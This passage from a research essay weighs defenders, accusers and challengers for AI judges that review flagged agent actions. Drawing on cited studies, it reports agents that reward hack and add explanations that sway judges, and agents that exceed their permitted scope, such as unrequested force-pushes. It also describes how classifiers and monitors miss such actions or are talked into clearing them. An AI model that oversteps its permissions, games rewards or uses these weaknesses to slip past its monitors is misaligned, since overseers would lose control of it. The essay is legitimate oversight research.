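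In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly told their judges not to treat explanations or justifications as faithful, and to focus on what the response actually did. They then used the judge's verdicts to penalize reward hacking while training a small model. Explanatory text was still correlated with slightly more judge errors, and it became more common in the model's reward hacks during this training. The instruction evidently didn't make the judge immune to explanations, though the correlations are weak, so the text can explain only a little of the judge's failure.

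Removing the reasoning altogether also causes errors. When *Gaming the Judge* withheld the original, unmanipulated reasoning from judges, they recognized fewer of the real successes. The drop reached about 13 points for o4-mini, and precision hardly improved. Judges apparently use the reasoning to work out what an action was for. In an audit, the same loss would appear as extra false alarms, which a defender is supposed to prevent.

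### Misread consent and missing facts

Supporters of a defense can also point to the dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier allowed. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misinterpreted the evidence of consent. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the existing history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as covering a later action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

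An accuser might well have exposed these mistakes, because in each one the classifier wrongly allowed a harmful action. A defender would have quoted the user's request as permission, which is the same mistake the classifier made. The misses are therefore a reason to hear both sides, and if anything a reason against consultancy, where the defender has no opponent.

A better judge might not need the opponent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios that each place one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two contexts and forbids it in the other two, for instance because someone has withdrawn the authority to approve it. On the 160 test cases, two of the eight models used as reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes. Another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.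 The evidence in these cases is clearer than a remark like "clean up the PR", so perfect scores don't mean the same models would avoid Anthropic's misses.

Jing and colleagues also tested a second reviewer with a veto on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. With Safeguard reviewing after Qwen3.5-27B, the veto blocked one wrong approval and 171 lawful requests. An accuser who can only argue should do less damage than a reviewer with a veto, but it would push the judge in the same direction, and a defender could help counter that.

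The other objection is that a judge who reads less may never see the facts that would show an action was innocent. Anthropic accepts this drawback in some cases. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

Ambiguous requests make the problem much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the benign ones, so a block was almost no evidence of harm. The overall miss rate was 81.0%, partly because agents could get the same results by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't review.

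In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out what the reviewers lacked. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope, and the Codex reviewer approved 78 of 84. The reviewers judged different actions with different models, so the difference in approval rates can't be attributed to what they read. But the results do show that access to the agent's updates and tool outputs was not enough to prevent such approvals.

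The main problem was unstated rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, such as staying within the user's own files. A defender who saw the same record couldn't have found those rules either.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues then had nine models judge the same recorded actions, varying the information the models were given. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 25% of authorized ones. Adding tool outputs and details of the affected objects, such as their owners, cut the false alarms to 16%, but the models still missed 59% of out-of-scope actions. Adding a written statement of the permitted scope instead cut both error rates to 9%. With the scope statement, tool outputs and object details together, the miss rate fell to 1%.

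These results support the complaint about missing facts, since the extra information cleared innocent actions. But none of it was an explanation from the agent. The software around the agent can fetch an owner's name or a list of permitted targets and give it to the judge. Anthropic moved in this direction after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. It gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Across Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

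But the designers have to know in advance which facts the judge will need. They can automatically tell the judge who owns each file, but they may not think to mention a nightly job that restores a deleted folder. A defender who can search would be most useful for finding facts the designers didn't anticipate, and could give the judge the relevant document with little or no argument.

### A second look as the baseline

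Auto mode's second stage already does much of what a defender is meant to do, without anyone arguing the agent's side. It reviews flags that are mostly false and clears nearly all of them. The results below come from applying Anthropic's error rates on real traffic and real overeager actions to the earlier example of 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
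| Flagged by the first stage | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage clears 95% of the false flags and 11% of the true ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 19 (0.89/0.047), compared with 9 for the hypothetical defense in the earlier example. A defender who replaced it would have to beat a ratio of 19 at a similar cost.

The ratio of 19 probably overstates the second stage's performance. The harmful and benign actions came from different sources, and Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 overeager actions. The first stage also answers without reasoning, so it leaves many easy mistakes for the second stage to correct.

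A defender could instead come after the second stage, where the remaining flags are harder. If it still cleared 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, it would prevent 360 false alarms and let through about 8 more harmful actions, or roughly 43 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. In Claude Code, where a false alarm usually leads to one retry, that is a poor trade if the harmful action is a deleted database. It could be a good trade in an audit where each false alarm takes an hour of an investigator's time and the typical harmful action is easy to reverse.

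## The case for a challenger with no fixed side

A defender contests every accusation, weak or strong, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. A challenger instead tests whatever verdict an investigator proposes, and may agree with it.

The most detailed test of this idea comes from computer security. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), a system for sorting security alerts. The alerts concern network activity, such as logins and web requests, rather than the conduct of AI agents, but the task is similar because most alerts are benign and someone has to decide which to dismiss and which to escalate to a human analyst. No suspect explains its behavior to AIDA, however, so the results can't show how a challenger would cope with a persuasive suspect.

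### The four roles in AIDA

The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to look for. It sends its requests to the Executor, an ordinary program that searches the security logs. Once the Strategist has enough evidence, or has used up its five searches, it must commit to a verdict, cite the evidence for it and state its confidence.

The Adversary, also a language model, is the challenger. It checks whether the evidence supports the Strategist's claims, whether anything contradicts the verdict, and whether some missing fact could change it. It can't run searches. The Judge, a third language model, then rules on the alert or sends the Strategist a question. The process runs for at most three rounds.

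All four work from a shared record, the Investigation Ledger, which they can add to without changing existing entries. The Executor notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed to run, so nobody mistakes a failed search for one that found nothing. The Adversary sees this evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, which might lead it to the same conclusion. The Strategist commits to a verdict first, so the Adversary has a fixed claim to test.

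The Adversary's instructions state that it is "not here to disagree by default" and that agreement is a valid outcome. It therefore examines every verdict but should attack only the ones it finds flawed.

One alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven successful logins to the same account from one address within three minutes. It proposed to escalate, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins seemed too fast for a person and looked like a script. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. It rated the strength of its challenge at 0.85. The Judge dismissed the alert, which was in fact benign.

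Nothing in the ledger showed that a mail program had reconnected. The Judge relied instead on finding no sign of an attack after a search it considered complete. The same reasoning could clear an intruder who had the right password and was already inside the network.

### Five standard approaches and the failure of self-review

Tsegai and colleagues also built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded network activity that included an attack in several stages. It contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to the attack. They first used it to test five standard ways of organizing an investigation, all with the same model (GPT-4.1) and the same search tools:

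- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising.

The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, did best but still missed 91 attacks (40.4%). Self-Refine and CoVe became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and creating 79. Most of the new errors were benign alerts that it now escalated, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe corrected 25 errors and created 132. The number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67, and its published scores imply that its false alarms rose from 16 to 69.

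Tsegai and colleagues attribute this to the shared context, in which the reviewer rereads its own reasoning and often reinterprets it without new evidence. Self-Refine's review retrieved no new record before 74 of its 95 changes. AIDA's separate Adversary is meant to solve this problem.

Other evidence suggests that a fresh context has limited benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song graded the reviews by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The first two scores were not significantly different, and Song excluded one run of the single-review condition because its records were unverifiable.

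Which model does the reviewing may also matter. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. The same model then reviewed the solutions, seeing only each problem and the end of its solution, and wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers (35%). A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly rejected one. Gemini also rejected more of the wrong answers (85% against 56%), so part of the difference is that it rejected answers more readily. AIDA uses one model for all its reasoning roles, and an audit might do better with a challenger from a different developer.

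### Stricter evidence for dismissal

The five approaches often treated an empty search as a sign of innocence, though it may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records.

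The approaches also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it. This is strange, since an analyst will review an escalated alert but may never see a dismissed one.

AIDA's Judge therefore applies unequal standards. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and either positive evidence of a benign explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert to dismiss it. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing and 2.27 before escalating. In the earlier example of the 400 deleted files, such a judge could clear the deletion after finding a work ticket for it, but not merely because a search for complaints about missing files found none.

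Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, give another reason to be stricter about dismissal. They asked language models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and supplied notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never lowered accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Models apparently examine reassurances, which make up a defender's brief, less carefully than accusations.

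Telling the models to be skeptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy when given false reassurances rose by 12 points after a separate step checked each note against the code and the model was shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

When harmful actions are rarer, a strict standard for dismissing alerts produces more false alarms per harmful action. ALERT-BENCH has about 4.5 benign alerts for each attack, while the earlier worked example has 55.5, so the same standard would produce about twelve times as many false alarms per harmful action in that example.

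### Where AIDA's gains came from

AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attacks (96.9%). Its precision was 94.8%, so it must have escalated about 230 alerts (218/0.948), of which 12 were false alarms. Those 12 make up 1.2% of the 1,022 benign alerts.

The false alarms of Direct-Prompt follow from its F1 score of 0.744. With TP for attacks caught, FN for misses and FP for false alarms,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).

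Direct-Prompt caught 134 attacks and missed 91. Solving 268/(268 + 91 + FP) = 0.744 for the number of false alarms (FP) gives one. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

| Approach | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 |
| CoVe | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA before the challenge | 7 | 43 |
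| AIDA | 7 | 12 |

AIDA had 84 fewer misses than Direct-Prompt, a large improvement. But it also had 11 more false alarms, which are the problem a defender is supposed to solve.

The row for AIDA before the challenge shows that the Strategist had already brought the misses down to 7, but it also raised 43 false alarms. After the Adversary's challenge, the Judge overturned the Strategist on 31 alerts. All 31 were false alarms, so the challenge and ruling removed 72% of the false alarms without clearing any of the 218 real attacks.

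The Strategist's low miss rate is probably due in large part to its instructions. They say that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that a search that finds nothing doesn't show an alert is benign. They also advise escalating when the alert itself shows signs of an attacker's tool, even if searches find little else. If so, the unequal standards prevented the misses, and the challenge then removed the false alarms those standards had caused.

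The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules, both triggered by web requests that return errors, accounted for 220 of the 225 attacks and none of the benign alerts. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 5 attacks and raised no false alarms, which beats AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known this before seeing which alerts were attacks, but Tsegai and colleagues did calibrate AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Flags on AI agents are unlikely to be so easy to separate by type.

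AIDA did perform well on a second scenario with different attacks, missing one of the 20 attacks among 337 alerts and raising two false alarms. But its performance depends heavily on the model. On a 300-alert subset of the main benchmark, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of 54 attacks.

With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about $0.11 and took 12.7 seconds per alert. The cheapest of the five approaches cost $0.016 per alert. If that was Direct-Prompt, which used the fewest tokens, AIDA cost about $116 more over the whole set, or $1.40 for each additional attack it caught.

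The challenge and the ruling account for most of this expense. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time on the same 300 alerts. The error counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Roles | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
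| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Adding a challenger (the Adversary) to the Strategist and Judge removed three false alarms but added two misses, and used 2.4 times as many tokens. If a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the version without the Adversary did better. The numbers are too small to establish which version is better, and only removing the Judge made a statistically significant difference.

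Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, also found that the role that assesses the evidence matters more than the roles that argue. In their procedure, two models propose quotations that bear on a claim, and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes without knowing what the proposer wanted it to show. The outcome depended on which model served as auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. A single judge was right on 186 of 300 claims. Replacing the judge's verdict with the procedure's whenever the procedure reached one raised this to 195, but a majority vote over five answers from the same judge gave 196 at a similar cost.

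The tests of AIDA did not include a similar vote. Self-Consistency takes a vote, but among ReAct investigations that missed about half of the attacks. A vote among five Strategists might do as well as the full system and would use slightly fewer tokens, about 33,700 per alert.

### Narrowing a dispute until a weak judge can check it

AIDA's challenger can agree with the investigator, but the two don't negotiate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and let both sides change their answers. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, lists every specific point of conflict and states which model has the better case on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns, and then a weaker judge reads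 their final positions and decides.

The aim is to find the crux, which is the premise, step or subquestion that the disagreement depends on. In the deleted-files case, an accuser might argue that the agent exceeded its task, while a defender might argue that the user had approved the cleanup. The crux could be whether the approval covered the folder those files were in. A judge who can't follow the whole log could still check this by reading the approval.

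Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. They compared it with a debate in which neither model could change its answer. Across 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, judges were right an average of 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12. The largest gain came with a very small judge, Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy on one set of science questions was 46.8% with debate and 74.3% with disagreement resolution.

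The judges were probably not checking cruxes, though. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In most of its wrong verdicts, then, either the model with the right answer must have given way to the other or both must have ended up wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps. The method works mainly by having the strong models settle the question themselves.

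Simpler methods also had similar averages. Showing the judge two independent arguments gave 57.0%. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have given 64.6%, better than disagreement resolution, but an overseer may not know which model is stronger. Disagreement resolution kept its advantage over debate in 11 of 12 combinations when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. With more capable judges, however, debate did about 3 points better.

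Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth. An audit can't assume this of the investigated agent. If an accuser is talked out of a correct charge, the judge will see two models in agreement and have little reason to look further.

### The reply from supporters of a fixed defender

A supporter of a fixed defender could point out that AIDA's challenger acted like one in practice. All 31 of the verdicts it helped to overturn were accusations against benign alerts. It also tested proposed dismissals, which a fixed defender wouldn't do, but this prevented no misses. It rated its challenge at 0.2 or lower on every verdict the Judge upheld, including all seven dismissals of real attacks. It did, though, have few chances to prevent a miss. Three of the seven missed attacks had log lines identical to benign ones apart from the time and a process number, so the alert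 itself contained no sign of an attack.

A challenger with no fixed side would also do the same job as a defender for much of an audit. When a monitor flags an action and the investigator agrees, either one would argue that the action is benign. The roles differ when the investigator proposes to clear the action. The challenger would then argue against clearing it, but a defender would have nothing to add, so nobody would test the proposal unless the audit also had an accuser.

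A better argument for a defender is that the Strategist made fewer than half as many searches before escalating as before dismissing. The lone investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model similarly stops after finding evidence of harm. The Adversary had no search tools, so it couldn't make up for this. In AIDA's second scenario, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a long sweep of requests, found only the original alert, and proposed to dismiss it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed, and AIDA missed the attack. A defender with its own tools could do the searches that the Strategist skipped before escalating, but so could a challenger. The missing searches are therefore more an argument against AIDA's design than against challengers.

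A challenger with no fixed side is also free to agree. Of the 261 alerts that AIDA's Strategist wanted to escalate, 218 were real attacks and only 43 (16%) were false alarms that deserved an objection. The challenger objected strongly to 31 alerts and was right every time, which made its objections very useful to the Judge. It accepted the other 12 false alarms, which a defender would have had to contest, but a defender would also have had to contest the 218 real attacks.

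Assigning a side doesn't guarantee that a model will argue it well, either. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used AI reviewers to filter reports of software flaws, many of which were plausible but wrong. Some reviewers argued that a reported flaw was real, and others were told to disprove it, which is close to a defender's task. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 reports. Agarwal doesn't establish how many of the rejected reports were correct, but the reviewers unanimously rejected at least one real flaw, which later received an official vulnerability number. Ten reviewers also unanimously endorsed a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that didn't exist, and the error went unnoticed until another agent compiled and tested the code.

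## Whether a weaker judge can tell a sound defense from a persuasive one

A defense helps only if the judge can tell when to believe it, and the judge may well be a weaker model than the defender. Howe and Carroll's small monitor approved violations after reading the agent's motivated reasoning. Most evidence on weaker judges comes from debates about questions with known answers, where experimenters can count how often the judge accepts a wrong answer.

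### Debate and consultancy in 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Without help, model judges chose the correct answer from two options 48% of the time, and human judges 60%. Consultancy raised these figures to 54% and 78%, and debate raised them to 76% and 88%.

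Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and letting the judge answer alone on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than the judge alone. Debate helped more when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

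An audit could resemble either case. A defender who can search work tickets that the judge hasn't seen is like Khan and colleagues' debaters, provided that the judge can verify the quotations. A defender who has only the same log as the judge has to help the judge reason better about it, which is harder.

### Proposer-critic debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case. A proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A critic, which is the same model in a different role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the paper also tests consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

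The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without a mistake.

The proposer is like an investigated agent that defends its own work. The critic is closer to a challenger than to an accuser, because it can agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues call an endorsed wrong answer a false positive, which in an audit corresponds to a miss, a harmful action that the judge clears. Their false negative, a rejected right answer, corresponds to a false alarm that the judge lets stand.

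The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. A judge who endorses everything scores low even if most of the answers are right. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. It also gives the critic's lead over a judge who saw only the solution, calculated from the published error rates.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from debate (points) |
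|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 19 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 18 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 12 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | −6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | 1 | −0.2 |

Of the five changes, only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic claims.

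A critic that is better at solving the problems doesn't necessarily help the judge. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13 percentage points more of the programming tasks than Qwen3-4B, but as a critic it was hardly better than its judge at spotting wrong solutions, and debate didn't help.

To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the transcripts, or a sample of them for the programming tasks, and record whether the judge did any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. Where debate helped, judges did their own checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. But gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and only 31% under debate, and Qwen3-4B's share fell from 67% to 53%. These judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it.

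One programming task asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted sums that were too small for any tree with that many nodes. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program without a debate, it reran the sample inputs and endorsed the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the smallest possible sum. The judge then made up a case with three nodes and a sum of 3, worked out that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

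In a case with gpt-oss, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, but the judge responded with a table that credited the program with a special rule for zero that didn't exist, and endorsed the program with a confidence of 0.99.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether careful checking would help a judge whose critic is no better than itself.

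### A better judge as the alternative

Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a company that trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The judge is needed if the critic might lie, but no participant in this experiment had to argue for something it thought was false.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that served as proposer and critic. Macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, while under debate it stayed at about 83%. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, so a company that can afford a stronger judge may have little need for debate.

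The judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt warned the judge that the proposer's defense might be biased and told it to verify the program independently. Removing these and other instructions raised the smaller Qwen judge's consultancy score by 8 points and reduced debate's gain to 7.3 points. The instructions had apparently led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both rightly thought a program was correct, but the judge rejected it for overwriting the last item of a list, even though the preceding line of code prevents this.

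The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because the model more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. A warning to distrust the defense can therefore help one judge and harm another, so a company would have to test the warning on the judge it plans to use.

### One critique in place of a full debate

Most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues ran a shorter version in which the judge read only the proposer's solution and the critic's assessment of it. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6, not counting the solution itself.

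The extra speeches moved 104 of the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way. Its error rate barely changed because it endorsed more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Adding a second advocate was not a substitute for adding a critic. When two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B did significantly worse.

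The shorter version contains no defense. Once a critic had assessed the work, the judge gained nothing from hearing the proposer argue for it. This counts against having the investigated agent defend itself, but not necessarily against having a separate defender. In an audit, the monitor makes the first claim, that an action looks harmful, and the defender may be the first to examine that claim independently. If so, the defender fills the critic's role, and the finding supports having one. However, the defender must dispute the monitor's claim, while the critic was free to agree with the proposer.

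### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judge in an audit sees each action after it has been flagged, and may start out believing the accusation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each one, participants first picked one of two general statements, such as "supersonic aircraft exist" or "nobody has built a supersonic aircraft." The researchers used these answers to ensure that roughly half of the judges began with the true belief.

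The participants then chose between two specific claims on the same topic, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research. They answered the same question again after reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing each person's two answers separates the effect of the debate from what the person already believed.

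Of 92 people who read a debate, 38 were right beforehand (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). 19 switched from wrong to right, and 4 from right to wrong. Of 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. 16 switched from wrong to right, and 18 from right to wrong, but the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than among the debate readers.

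Debate clearly moved more people to the right answer than away from it, but with only 92 people, the 57.6% who answered correctly afterward is not reliably above chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Among people who began with the false general belief, only 44% gave the right answer after the debate.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and three other commercial models changed little. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. None of these judges is a current model.

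These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues also added a true or false general belief to the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's shares of right answers before and after were as follows.

| Planted belief | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

When the judge heard from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it drifted toward the consultant's answer. It could find support for either side after hearing two debaters, and it moved slightly further toward the belief it started with. Other models behaved differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate.

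A judge instructed to hold a belief may stick to it simply because it is playing the assigned role. But an audit's judge also receives its starting point as text, through a flag and perhaps the monitor's reasons. If it behaves like Claude Sonnet 4, hearing both sides could leave it more convinced that the flag is correct. A designer could test this by showing the judge the same case with and without the monitor's opinion.

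The human results are not a good reason to prefer human judges. Even after losing accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 without a planted belief was right 79% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people. The models did better because they had probably seen the facts in training. They won't have seen whether a particular user approved a deletion, so much of the advantage would disappear in an audit.

### A defense heard alone

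The closest evidence on an unopposed defender comes from consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer to a judge. In one version, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

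Elasky and colleagues' results show how much difference a defense alone can make. The rates below are calculated from their published figures for three of the pairings.

| Judge | Error | Solution only | With a defense | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wrong answers endorsed | 40% | 70% | 47% |
| | Right answers rejected | 35% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Wrong answers endorsed | 64% | 61% | 33% |
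| | Right answers rejected | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Wrong answers endorsed | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| | Right answers rejected | 5% | 7% | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 judged 47 wrong solutions and 72 right ones. After reading a defense, it endorsed 33 of the wrong solutions, up from 19, and 69 of the right ones, up from 47. Both rates rose by about 30 percentage points, so the defense made the judge more likely to endorse a solution but no better at telling right from wrong. In an audit, such a defense would remove most of the false alarms, but the judge would also clear 70% of the harmful actions.

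The other two judges didn't become more likely to endorse solutions. The defense changed more than a hundred of Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts, but about equally in both directions, so consultancy doesn't always inflate agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed unusually few solutions before the defense, as an audit's judge might if it took every flag seriously, so the defense had more verdicts it could turn into endorsements.

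In at least 89% of the puzzles where Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash endorsed a wrong answer, they accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of the examples. In one case, the consultant described the output as four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. Opus 4.5 confirmed the rows that fit this description but never checked it against the third example, which contradicts it.

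Something similar could happen with the 400 deleted files. If the defender describes the deletion as routine cleanup, the judge may check whether the commands look like cleanup but not whether the user's approval covered that folder. Anthropic's classifier made this kind of mistake about consent even without a defender.

The monitor's reasons for the flag give the judge some opposing argument, but the monitor writes them before the defense exists, so it can't respond to the defense's claims. The safeguard that requires the least work is probably one independent critique of the defense before the judge rules. The company should first check on labeled cases that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge tests the critic's objections.

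The critic can also be wrong. On the programming tasks, critics rejected a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all cases, often after tracing the code incorrectly. On the puzzles, they did so in less than 2% of cases. Elasky and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a false claim about a program sound plausible because the judge doesn't run the code. An accuser's account of what a sequence of commands did would be similarly hard to check by reading.

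Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of whether a judge can tell sound defenses from persuasive ones. In the first worked example, only 1.8% of flagged actions are harmful, so a judge who accepted every defense would be right about 98% of the time and would clear every harmful action.

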